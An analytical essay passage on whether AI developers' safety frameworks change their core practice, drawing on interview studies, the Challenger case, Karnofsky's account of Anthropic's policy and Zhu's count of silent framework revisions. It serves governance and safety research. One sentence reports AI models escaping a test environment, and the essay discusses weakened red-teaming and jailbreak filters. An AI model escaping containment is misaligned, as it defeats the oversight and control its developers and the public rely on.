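Ahlawat and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this view, because some of the companies they studied had gone further. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three in social media. At some of these companies, products had to pass several reviews before release. Product teams documented risks and test results, and senior leaders read the documents closely enough to query data that looked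 cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch.

A scientist at a company with defined guidelines and release procedures still recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The interviewees generally had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. This is roughly what the theory of cascades predicts, since measuring a problem disturbs nobody else's plans, while fixing it may delay a launch. On one generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team kept the function because it would help sell the product, but accepted more caution in other parts of the system.

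Ethics staff did change products when they could point to a law, a problem with quality or a public crisis. When ethics work addressed no legal risk and conflicted strongly with the product's goals, one manager saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company will release.

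The researchers did not recruit from legal and policy departments, although one interviewee said that a single lawyer's objection could override any executive. The study therefore leaves out some of the people most able to stop a product. Many interviewees also admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions, so they may have had more or less influence than they realised. Most of their work concerned fairness, harmful content or misinformation, and companies might respond differently to a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

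The third study is closer to current safety work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding meant expensive rework. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Another team got into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused its sensors. The leaders ordered the testers to stop attacking, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

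Some red-teaming had become little more than checking lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. This may work very well for satisfying a regulator, but it is a poor way to find a danger that nobody has listed. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed only to avoid being last: "We won't be the least compliant in AI safety". In a better example, a company testing an AI therapy product arranged for a human counsellor to step in when a test user showed signs of distress.

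More than half of these interviewees had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and several were university researchers. A junior tester who is told to stop may never learn the reason, which could be a good one. Many of the products were specialised applications, for uses such as fashion or schooling, and the lists of banned terms reflect Chinese content rules. Ren and colleagues therefore show how managers can weaken a red team, but cannot establish that managers at the leading developers do so.

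Decoupling is also hard to disprove as a theory. If a company ignores its policy, a critic can call the policy decoupled from practice. If the company follows the policy, the critic can still call the practice decoupled from its goal, and for catastrophic risks hardly anyone can prove otherwise. The theory needs a prediction that could turn out false, and it also has a serious rival.

### Drifting without pretending

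The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle disaster of January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against it because the forecast was below freezing and they feared that the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

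*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NASA engineers had openly documented damage to the seals for years. Because the shuttle kept coming back safely, they came to see each flight as further evidence that the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly depart from a safety norm without disaster until the departure becomes the new norm. The managers who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

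At Tarnfield, the process might start with a filter that blocks 985 dangerous questions instead of 990. The testers look at the five extra misses, judge them harmless and approve the release, and nothing goes wrong. The next filter blocks 975. A few models later, 940 looks normal, and anyone who objects has to explain why a filter much like the previous ones is suddenly dangerous.

Vaughan's other main idea, structural secrecy, is that each unit in an organisation of specialists sees its own part of a problem and passes a summary upwards, so nobody has the whole picture. At Tarnfield, nobody has lied, but the testers see every question that got through, while the product team sees a score and the chief executive sees the word "passed".

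The difference from Meyer and Rowan's account affects how well penalties work. Penalties and publicity may force managers to take a policy seriously if they keep it only for display, but if they already believe they are following it, a penalty for dishonesty would do little to change what they do.

### The argument from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's ideas to AI developers by drawing on three disasters: *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms in these cases and argue that all four now operate together at the leading AI companies.

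| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI developers, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule kept slipping; Boeing was competing with a new Airbus | Developers race each other, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Models pass their tests and cause no visible catastrophe |
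| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators worked around small faults without reporting them | Safety staff's concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the aviation regulator | Developers write, run and enforce their own tests |

The paper's most important claim is that a company can complete every safety process it has promised and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within those processes. If so, more rules of the same kind would help little. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch, and to be able to halt a release without managers in that chain overriding them. They also want written answers to safety objections. These proposals would change who has authority, which is one of the four core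 features. Many of the ethics staff in the earlier interviews wanted similar changes.

All three cases ended in disaster, which limits the conclusions we can draw from them. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases do not show how often the mechanisms lead to failure. Suppose that 100 organisations run dangerous technology, that 90 of them have all four mechanisms, and that three suffer disasters for unrelated reasons. The probability that all three have the mechanisms is about 73% (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98). A researcher who studied only the failures would probably find the mechanisms in all three organisations, even though the mechanisms had caused none of the disasters.

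To learn whether the mechanisms raise the risk, researchers would also need to study organisations that had them and stayed safe. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered, including rail and health care. This makes it more likely that AI developers have the mechanisms too, but if nearly every organisation has them, they are less useful for predicting which ones will fail.

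The history of *Challenger* is still better evidence than a correlation alone, because investigators could trace how engineers' interpretation of the damage changed from flight to flight. Nobody has published a comparable record for an AI developer. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution at these companies now carry the burden of proof, and they cite works such as a 2016 model of an AI race and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Neither is evidence of how release meetings go today. They also cite the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026. That incident shows that containment failed, but it would show normalisation only if staff had seen smaller failures earlier and grown used to them.

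The technologies differ as well. An engineer can measure the erosion of a damaged seal, but AI developers have no mature standard for a safe model, so a lax practice may become the standard. Barkett and colleagues consider this a reason for more concern, and they may be right, but the lack of a standard also makes drift harder to demonstrate. They concede that AI developers discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough if authority and incentives stay the same.

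They also acknowledge that much of their evidence can be read another way. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, which fits normalisation but also fits companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at when policies are revised, since learning should lead to revisions after new safety information, and normalisation to revisions after competitive events. In practice these events may be hard to separate, because a rival's new model is both a commercial threat and new information about what models can do.

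### How evidence could separate the two explanations

Decoupling and gradual drift can both leave a company with a looser framework, so the direction of the revisions alone cannot distinguish them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog. A company that keeps its framework partly for display can be expected to announce what it tightens more readily than what it loosens. Structural secrecy also predicts gaps, because people writing a changelog record the changes they had in mind and miss others. But those gaps should be patchy, with loosened commitments no more likely to be left out than tightened ones.

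Suppose that Tarnfield revises its framework and changes twenty commitments, loosening twelve and tightening eight. Its changelog mentions ten of the changes.

| | Loosened changes mentioned | Tightened changes mentioned | Changes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern expected from structural secrecy | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 10 |
| Pattern expected from decoupling | 3 of 12 (25%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 10 |

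Comparing the two percentages in each row shows a difference between the changelogs that a count of omissions would miss, because both leave out ten changes. Zhu has made this comparison for the published frameworks.

A lopsided result would be evidence of decoupling, but it would not prove that anyone meant to mislead. As Zhu points out, the people who write changelogs may simply champion the new measures. At Tarnfield, someone who spent six months designing a new test will probably remember to announce it but may not think to mention the old requirement it replaced.

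The two explanations also differ in when the gap between policy and practice should appear. If Tarnfield adopted its filter rule for show, practice should fall short from the first release. Under normalisation, the first few filters would block 990 questions, and results would then slip gradually after releases in which nothing went wrong. Internal test results from a series of releases could therefore be better evidence than any changelog, but companies seldom publish them.

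## The view that safety commitments do change the core

Developers seldom publish the internal records that would show whether a safety commitment changed anything, so the best case for this view comes from people who have worked under one. The fullest account is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of a safety framework in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic released the third version in February 2026, he described how he thought the earlier versions had affected the company, for better and worse.

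He has a stake in the account he gives. He led the work on the new version, had pushed for it for about a year, and works for the company he describes, although he stresses that the views are his own. Outsiders can't check most of what he reports, but he is specific about which work the policy caused, and he blames himself for some of its faults.

### What the policy made people at Anthropic do

Karnofsky's main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developer has tried to block. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, a set of protections in its policy for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models now resist jailbreaks on these subjects better than they would have without this policy or one very like it. Researchers prioritised a new kind of filter, called Constitutional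 Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Besides inventing the filter, Anthropic needed engineers to build it into the systems that serve customers, keep it running cheaply and smoothly, and adapt those systems as the filter changed. Other people had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Anthropic's models on other platforms ran the same filter. These people all had different bosses, priorities and ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks such a project would normally end in weak protection, because only some people would care about it. But the policy made it clear to everyone that the company's leaders wanted it done, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people in the departments involved.

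Hannan and colleagues would call this a cascade. One rule forced changes in engineering, customer relations and dealings with partners, as we would expect if a commitment had done more than add a report. The effects also outlasted the launch. Anthropic published a report on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered changing the filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

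It is less clear how much all this improved safety. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post estimated that about ten hours of effort will jailbreak basically any model, which would hardly slow down someone serious about building a biological weapon. The critic also admitted to having spent perhaps five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether the goal deserved so much energy. If the critic is right, Anthropic's filter is an unusually demanding case of means–ends decoupling, because many departments rearranged their work around a safeguard that does not stop the people it is meant to stop.

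Karnofsky reports a more mixed result on security. The policy set off a company-wide effort to protect model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. He welcomes the extra capacity for security work, but says that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the new limits. He also worries that the focus on weights took effort away from dull, general improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

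### Why a defender of commitments wanted looser ones

The old policy contained little detail about the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years the company would build models that triggered these requirements. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security by then unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or slowed it almost as much.

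Karnofsky says that a target nobody expected to hit was bad for planning. The work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but for ASL-4 the choice seemed to be between long shots and small improvements made in the hope that the deadline would not arrive soon. The target also put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to find that its models were not dangerous enough to trigger it, because the opposite finding could have obliged the company to stop. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure.

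This could happen at Tarnfield. Suppose the twenty people who use its model in the biology test get a total of 202 steps right, an average of 10.1, when the threshold is 10. If crossing the threshold means six more weeks of work on the filter, the testers can simply report the result. If it means halting the company for two years, somebody will probably ask the experts to look at the borderline answers again. Marking three of the 202 steps wrong would lower the average to 9.95, and Tarnfield could carry on.

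Karnofsky concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Version 3 therefore drops the implied promise that Anthropic would stop on its own, and relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep people working towards the goals. He thinks the old policy mostly worked this way too. He doubts it ever made staff sacrifice everything else for safety, and he doesn't wish it had.

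He also thinks that a developer that stopped alone would usually achieve little. A developer can spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", unable to show that a risk is low or to convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped in such circumstances would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

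The argument about pressure is persuasive, but it proves less than Karnofsky needs. Commercial pressure could also distort the new risk reports, for instance if a frank report might frighten customers or attract a regulator's attention. Another remedy for biased judgement is outside review, which Karnofsky favours. He says Anthropic has begun one, but version 3 requires it only at a very high level of capability. He explains that hardly anyone has experience of such reviews and that sufficiently impartial reviewers are hard to find.

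Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason for the change that had more to do with competition. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that he told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky presents the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. Barkett and colleagues hoped to tell learning from drift by checking whether a revision followed new safety information or a competitive event, but two senior insiders have given one reason of each kind for this revision.

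### How talk can bind the speaker

Karnofsky relies heavily on embarrassment, and organisation theorists have tried to explain why it might work. Brunsson thought that talk could relieve the pressure on an organisation to act. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued almost the reverse in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility. They held that a gap between a company's words and actions can stimulate improvement. They call it aspirational talk when organisations describe themselves in ways their practices cannot yet match.

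*Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021), the later and fuller version of the theory, starts from the philosopher John Austin's observation that people do things by speaking. A priest who pronounces a couple married marries them by saying so. A company that promises to be carbon-neutral by 2030 also does something by speaking, since it makes a promise, but the result depends on years of work by other people, many of whom were not consulted. What happens in those years depends largely on who heard the promise and what they do about it. The promise is more likely to lead to action if a recognised leader makes it in public, and if campaigners, journalists or the company's own employees notice a gap between the promise and the company's conduct and object. They can then use the charge of hypocrisy to demand change.

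On this theory, vague wording helps while managers are still working out a policy, because it lets people who disagree support it. When the time comes to act, the same wording can get in the way, and it gives the company a convenient excuse if it fails. A framework that promises to prevent "severe" harm could therefore lead to a firmer commitment or provide excuses later, and nobody can tell which from the wording alone. Christensen and colleagues also warn of "aspirational inflation", in which audiences hear so many ambitions that they stop expecting any of them to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, an article from 2020, says that scholars disagree about whether such talk helps, and argues that managers who keep it up for too long can cause employees to disengage.

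The best-known case of companies talking themselves into a commitment is the Equator Principles, a set of voluntary social and environmental rules for banks financing projects such as dams, mines and power plants. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the principles in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*. Campaigners had attacked four large banks over the projects they financed, and in June 2003 these banks and six other institutions launched the principles. By September 2011, 70 institutions had adopted them. Joining was easy, and one campaigner said that a press release was enough. Some banks found ways round the rules. A consultant described banks inventing risk grades such as B+ to keep projects out of the strictest category, and a banker described relabelling project loans as corporate finance.

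The researchers interviewed 34 people and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. In the early years, banks mainly celebrated how many institutions had signed up, and campaigners replied that the principles were greenwash. From about 2007, the banks adopted their critics' terms and talked more and more about putting the principles into practice through training, new procedures and public reporting. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment", since a bank that has publicly accepted a standard can hardly object when someone asks it to comply. They call the gradual result "creeping commitment".

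Interviewees also described the principles as a Trojan horse. A bank would appoint a few sustainability specialists to handle compliance, who would then press for changes well beyond project finance, sometimes with help from outside campaigners. Some banks that had not adopted the principles said they feared that these "may get out of control", which suggests that they too thought a promise that required little at first could later require much more.

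Still, the study mostly shows a change in what banks said. Haack and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct evidence of less decoupling at any individual bank, and cannot tell whether criticism caused the shift. One campaigner recalled that banks would resist a demand, then return some years later with a watered-down version of it, such as a working group, which is a peripheral change. When the banks drafted a third version of the principles, BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors them, was still complaining that they financed tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling.

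The case is also hard to apply to AI. Project finance was a small business for most of the banks, so keeping the promise put little of their income at risk. For a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, a rule about releasing frontier models covers its main product.

The theory also fits awkwardly with part of Karnofsky's case. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a company acts dishonourably when it loosens a promise. In Haack and colleagues' account, that presumption is much of what traps a company. If outsiders gave it up, the embarrassment he relies on would probably weaken too. He does want revisions to meet some friction, but less than this one did.

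### Three routes from a promise to the core

A commitment could reach the core of a developer by changing what engineers must finish before a release, by attracting staff who then defend it, or by spreading to rivals and legislators until it is hard to abandon. A company might be affected in only one of these ways, and each should leave different evidence.

Anthropic's filter is the obvious example of a change in engineering. The same change at Tarnfield would mean that the filter had its own engineers and computing power, and that sales staff sometimes had to refuse a large customer an exemption. The commitment would have changed very little if engineers added the filter in the last week and every customer who asked for an exemption got one.

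It is harder to show that Tarnfield would not have built the filter anyway, perhaps to avoid a scandal. One check would be to compare subjects that the framework covers with forbidden subjects that it leaves out. Suppose that outside testers need forty hours to jailbreak the model on pathogens, which the framework covers, and only two hours on explosives, which Tarnfield also forbids but the framework does not cover. The framework may explain the gap, though a company might also work harder on pathogens because they could kill more people. If a rival without such a framework showed no similar gap, the framework would be a much more plausible explanation.

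Karnofsky now places a good deal of hope in staff. He expects some companies to adopt frameworks, employees who believe in them to do good work, and other companies to feel pressure to match the results that outsiders can see. He expects a commitment made for appearances, by a company with little interest in risk, to have almost no effect and to disappear once it becomes inconvenient. So he claims that frameworks help people who already care about safety to win arguments. Frameworks would bring such people into a company only indirectly, if outside pressure led it to hire them.

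If safety commitments were changing the core of a developer, we would expect job applicants to choose it partly for its safety framework, and the people hired to administer the framework to gain influence over budgets and release dates. Attempts to weaken the framework would be slow and would meet resistance from inside. Anthropic offers some support for this. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3 of its framework in February 2025 and describes the year that followed as "very long and effortful", which is consistent with structural inertia.

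The revision still went through. The critic who commented under his post says that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Employees had also dismissed the critic's warning that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable. The critic therefore regards version 3 as a broken promise, although the text had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic to work on the policy and then led the effort to loosen it, which suggests that people attracted by a commitment may put its purpose, as they understand it, ahead of its wording.

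Safety commitments were meant from early on to be copied by rivals and legislators. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that companies can voluntarily promise to tie safeguards to thresholds, and that regulators could also enforce such promises. Frameworks have spread, and by METR's count four more companies have joined the sixteen that promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. But governments were asking for frameworks at that summit, so later adopters may have been responding to governments rather than to a rival. Better evidence of copying would be a safeguard that appeared at one developer and then at its competitors before any government had asked for it.

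Copying another company's safety framework changes the core only if the practice is copied too. Several American states now require large developers to have frameworks, but in February 2026 Karnofsky did not think that legislators had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He expects them to require mainly what developers already do without losing much speed. If he is right, a safeguard usually has to stop slowing developers down much before it can become law, but after that a company can no longer drop it when its leaders lose interest. Rivals can also follow a company that weakens its commitments. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt policies like version 3, and responds to the worry this raises by saying that outsiders can compare the quality of the companies' actual reports and roadmaps.

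### The argument from money

In July 2024, however, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes this as a prediction of what happened to Anthropic's policy.

Their argument begins with the cost of staying at the frontier, which takes enormous amounts of computing power that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for. These backers want a return, and would do better to fund someone else if they had serious reason to think a developer might spend billions on a model and then refuse to sell it for reasons beyond legal liability. A developer that cares about safety must therefore act like any other profit-maximising company or lose its place to one that does.

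Like Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia, this is an argument about selection. Developers that put safety ahead of profit would drop out of the race, even if no one acted in bad faith. Hermle and Leicht also doubted that publicity could hold companies to their word. Meta had no framework at the time, and its business did not seem to suffer. Meta has since published one, so perhaps it did feel some pressure, but publishing a framework is easier than following it.

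The defenders concede much of this. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he says this was never a core goal. When METR first proposed frameworks, it suggested a clause that would let a developer continue if others were rushing ahead, provided the developer openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. In Karnofsky's view, version 3 gave up a promise that would not have held anyway.

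His reply is essentially that inconvenience comes in degrees. Anthropic built its filter even though it took up engineers' time and annoyed customers. Hermle and Leicht can answer that backers will tolerate small inconveniences, and they accept that technical safety work survives where it also improves the product. But a filter that sometimes blocks harmless questions makes the product worse for the customers who ask them, so the example is some evidence against their view.

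Both sides therefore expect developers to keep promises that demand little and to break a promise to halt for years. They disagree about the sacrifices in between, such as a six-week delay or the loss of a large customer, and evidence can settle that disagreement. A researcher could rank commitments by the sacrifice each required when it came due, and find the point at which companies stopped keeping them. If Hermle and Leicht are right about the cause, the same developer should also break its commitments more readily when it is about to raise money than when it has just done so.

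Evidence of this kind would not show whether one developer stopping alone would make the world safer, since that depends on how rivals and governments would react. It also cannot settle how much lost business a given reduction in risk is worth. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", but someone who thinks the danger is much greater than he does could accept all his facts and still want Anthropic to accept far more business pain.

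## Whether revisions have loosened or tightened the written frameworks

Few outsiders can see what a company gives up to meet a commitment, but anyone can compare the wording of an old framework with that of its replacement. Zhu did this in September 2026 and found that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments loosened them. That figure can mislead because it leaves out the new commitments developers were adding, and it gives a promise to stop training the same weight as a promise to hold a review meeting.

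### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks that twelve developers had published, along with each developer's own account of what it had changed. Zhu then coded 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions, ranging in strength from "must" to "may".

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the newer version as additions. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would publish, or what followed from a result. New wording with the same force did not count. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu classed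 it as weakened.

Suppose Tarnfield writes in its framework that it "will" test its models for biological risk every three months, and in the next version that it "aims to" test them every six. Zhu would count this as one material change, a weakening. The change is silent if Tarnfield's changelog doesn't mention testing. An entry such as "We now aim to test every six months instead of every three" would disclose the change fully, while "We have updated our testing schedule" would disclose it only in part, because a reader couldn't tell whether testing had become more or less frequent.

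Zhu's silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account. It comes in two forms:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them clearly, 31 partly, and 27 not at all. The share of changes left unannounced is 0.67 if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 0.31 if they are not (the lenient rate). Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, but most of it explained why the company had loosened its commitments, and little of it listed which ones.

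### What the count shows

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
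| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | No account published |

By Zhu's count, developers weakened, removed or moved a commitment in 230 of 306 changes to existing text, or 75%. Excluding changes that loosened a commitment in some respects and tightened it in others, the share is 70%. Eight revisions came with an account of what had changed, but developers did not mention 64% of the material changes in that account on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one.

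The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Together with the 76 they strengthened, these come to 249, slightly more than the 230 they loosened. The frameworks have therefore become both looser and longer. Meta is the extreme case. It added 57 commitments to a framework that previously had 49, and strengthened slightly more of the old ones than it weakened. But a new promise does not necessarily make up for an old one. A company that drops a promise to halt training and adds three promises to publish something has a longer framework but more freedom to continue training.

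The companies' accounts also report strengthenings more often than weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent, and the difference ran the same way in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu concludes that this is the pattern expected from decoupling. But for about a third of all material changes, the company named only the general subject. Zhu thinks this fits structural secrecy better, because people tend to describe a revision theme by theme.

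The evidence for decoupling is weaker than those two percentages suggest. On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silent. Companies mentioned the subject of a loosened commitment about as often as that of a tightened one, but were less likely to say which way it had changed. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't say that the interval got longer. This is a milder fault than leaving the change out, because anyone who reads the changelog knows which commitment to check.

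Zhu also sorted the changes by subject. The percentages in this table cover only revisions that came with an account.

| What the clause concerns | Material changes | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who oversees | 86 | 78% |
| Trigger or threshold | 69 | 60% |
| Mitigation | 69 | 71% |
| Method of testing | 65 | 72% |
| Consequence of a test result | 60 | 53% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 69% |
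| Security | 34 | 55% |
| Scope of testing | 30 | 46% |
| Involvement of third parties | 20 | 59% |

Clauses on governance, triggers and consequences come closest to the core of a company, because they set who decides, when the company must act and what it must do. Changes to these clauses make up about 45% of all material changes, so developers have revised more than peripheral matters. The breakdown does not show whether developers were more likely to change these clauses than others, because it does not include how many commitments of each kind they left unchanged.

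Changes to governance were silent more often than changes to any other subject. That is a little worrying for anyone interested in authority, but Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between the subjects, and some of the numbers are small. Governance changes may also be silent simply because few people would notice them. The replacement of three named councils at Google DeepMind with an "appropriate governance function" is much less noticeable than a company dropping its promise to pause.

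### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. All the independent checks came from Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments were coded as weakenings, but a second human coder would have been better.

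The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they loosened or tightened commitments, but much less on whether a company had announced a change. On that question, two other Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Re-examining disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate barely changed. The finding that developers mostly loosened existing commitments is therefore better supported than any particular figure for how often changes went unannounced.

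Nobody has made the same measurement for, say, airline safety rules, so we also don't know whether 64% is unusually high. And the study covers only text, so it doesn't show whether developers follow the rules they keep or stop following the ones they delete.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most important clause in Anthropic's policy governed whether the company could continue training. In version 1.0, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 2.0, from October 2024, was already softer: if the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler measures that gave the same assurance.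 Zhu counts this as a silent weakening, whereas Anthropic's changelog described the update as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

A narrower promise to pause remained in place until February 2026, when Anthropic issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The differences from version 2.2 are clearest side by side.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Question for the company |
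|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training any model that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place | Delay "highly capable" models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safety measures | May we train? |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended to the whole industry | May we train? |
| Automated AI research | Make a case that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Recommended to the whole industry, at a much higher threshold | May we carry on? |
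| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones | What do we publish? |
| Plans | Non-binding descriptions on a web page | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" | What do we publish? |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A full published review, if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report | Who checks us? |

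The first three rows concern the core, and in each of them Anthropic turned a duty of its own into a conditional duty or a recommendation. Most of what it added concerns publication, but one addition changes who has authority. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are just as risky. The roadmap could also reach the core if managers moved staff and computing power to meet its goals. By April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Neither goal sounds likely to delay a product.

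Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" summarised the reason Anthropic gives in the policy, which is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises only the measures it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and recommends the rest to all developers.

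This argument is open to dispute on two points. First, Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a problem. Second, every developer can reason the same way. If five companies each refuse to stop unless the others do, all five carry on, even if they would all prefer to stop together. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem, and thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

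In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give probably the fairest outside assessment. They disliked version 3.0 at first but warmed to it, partly because the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody would keep. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones.

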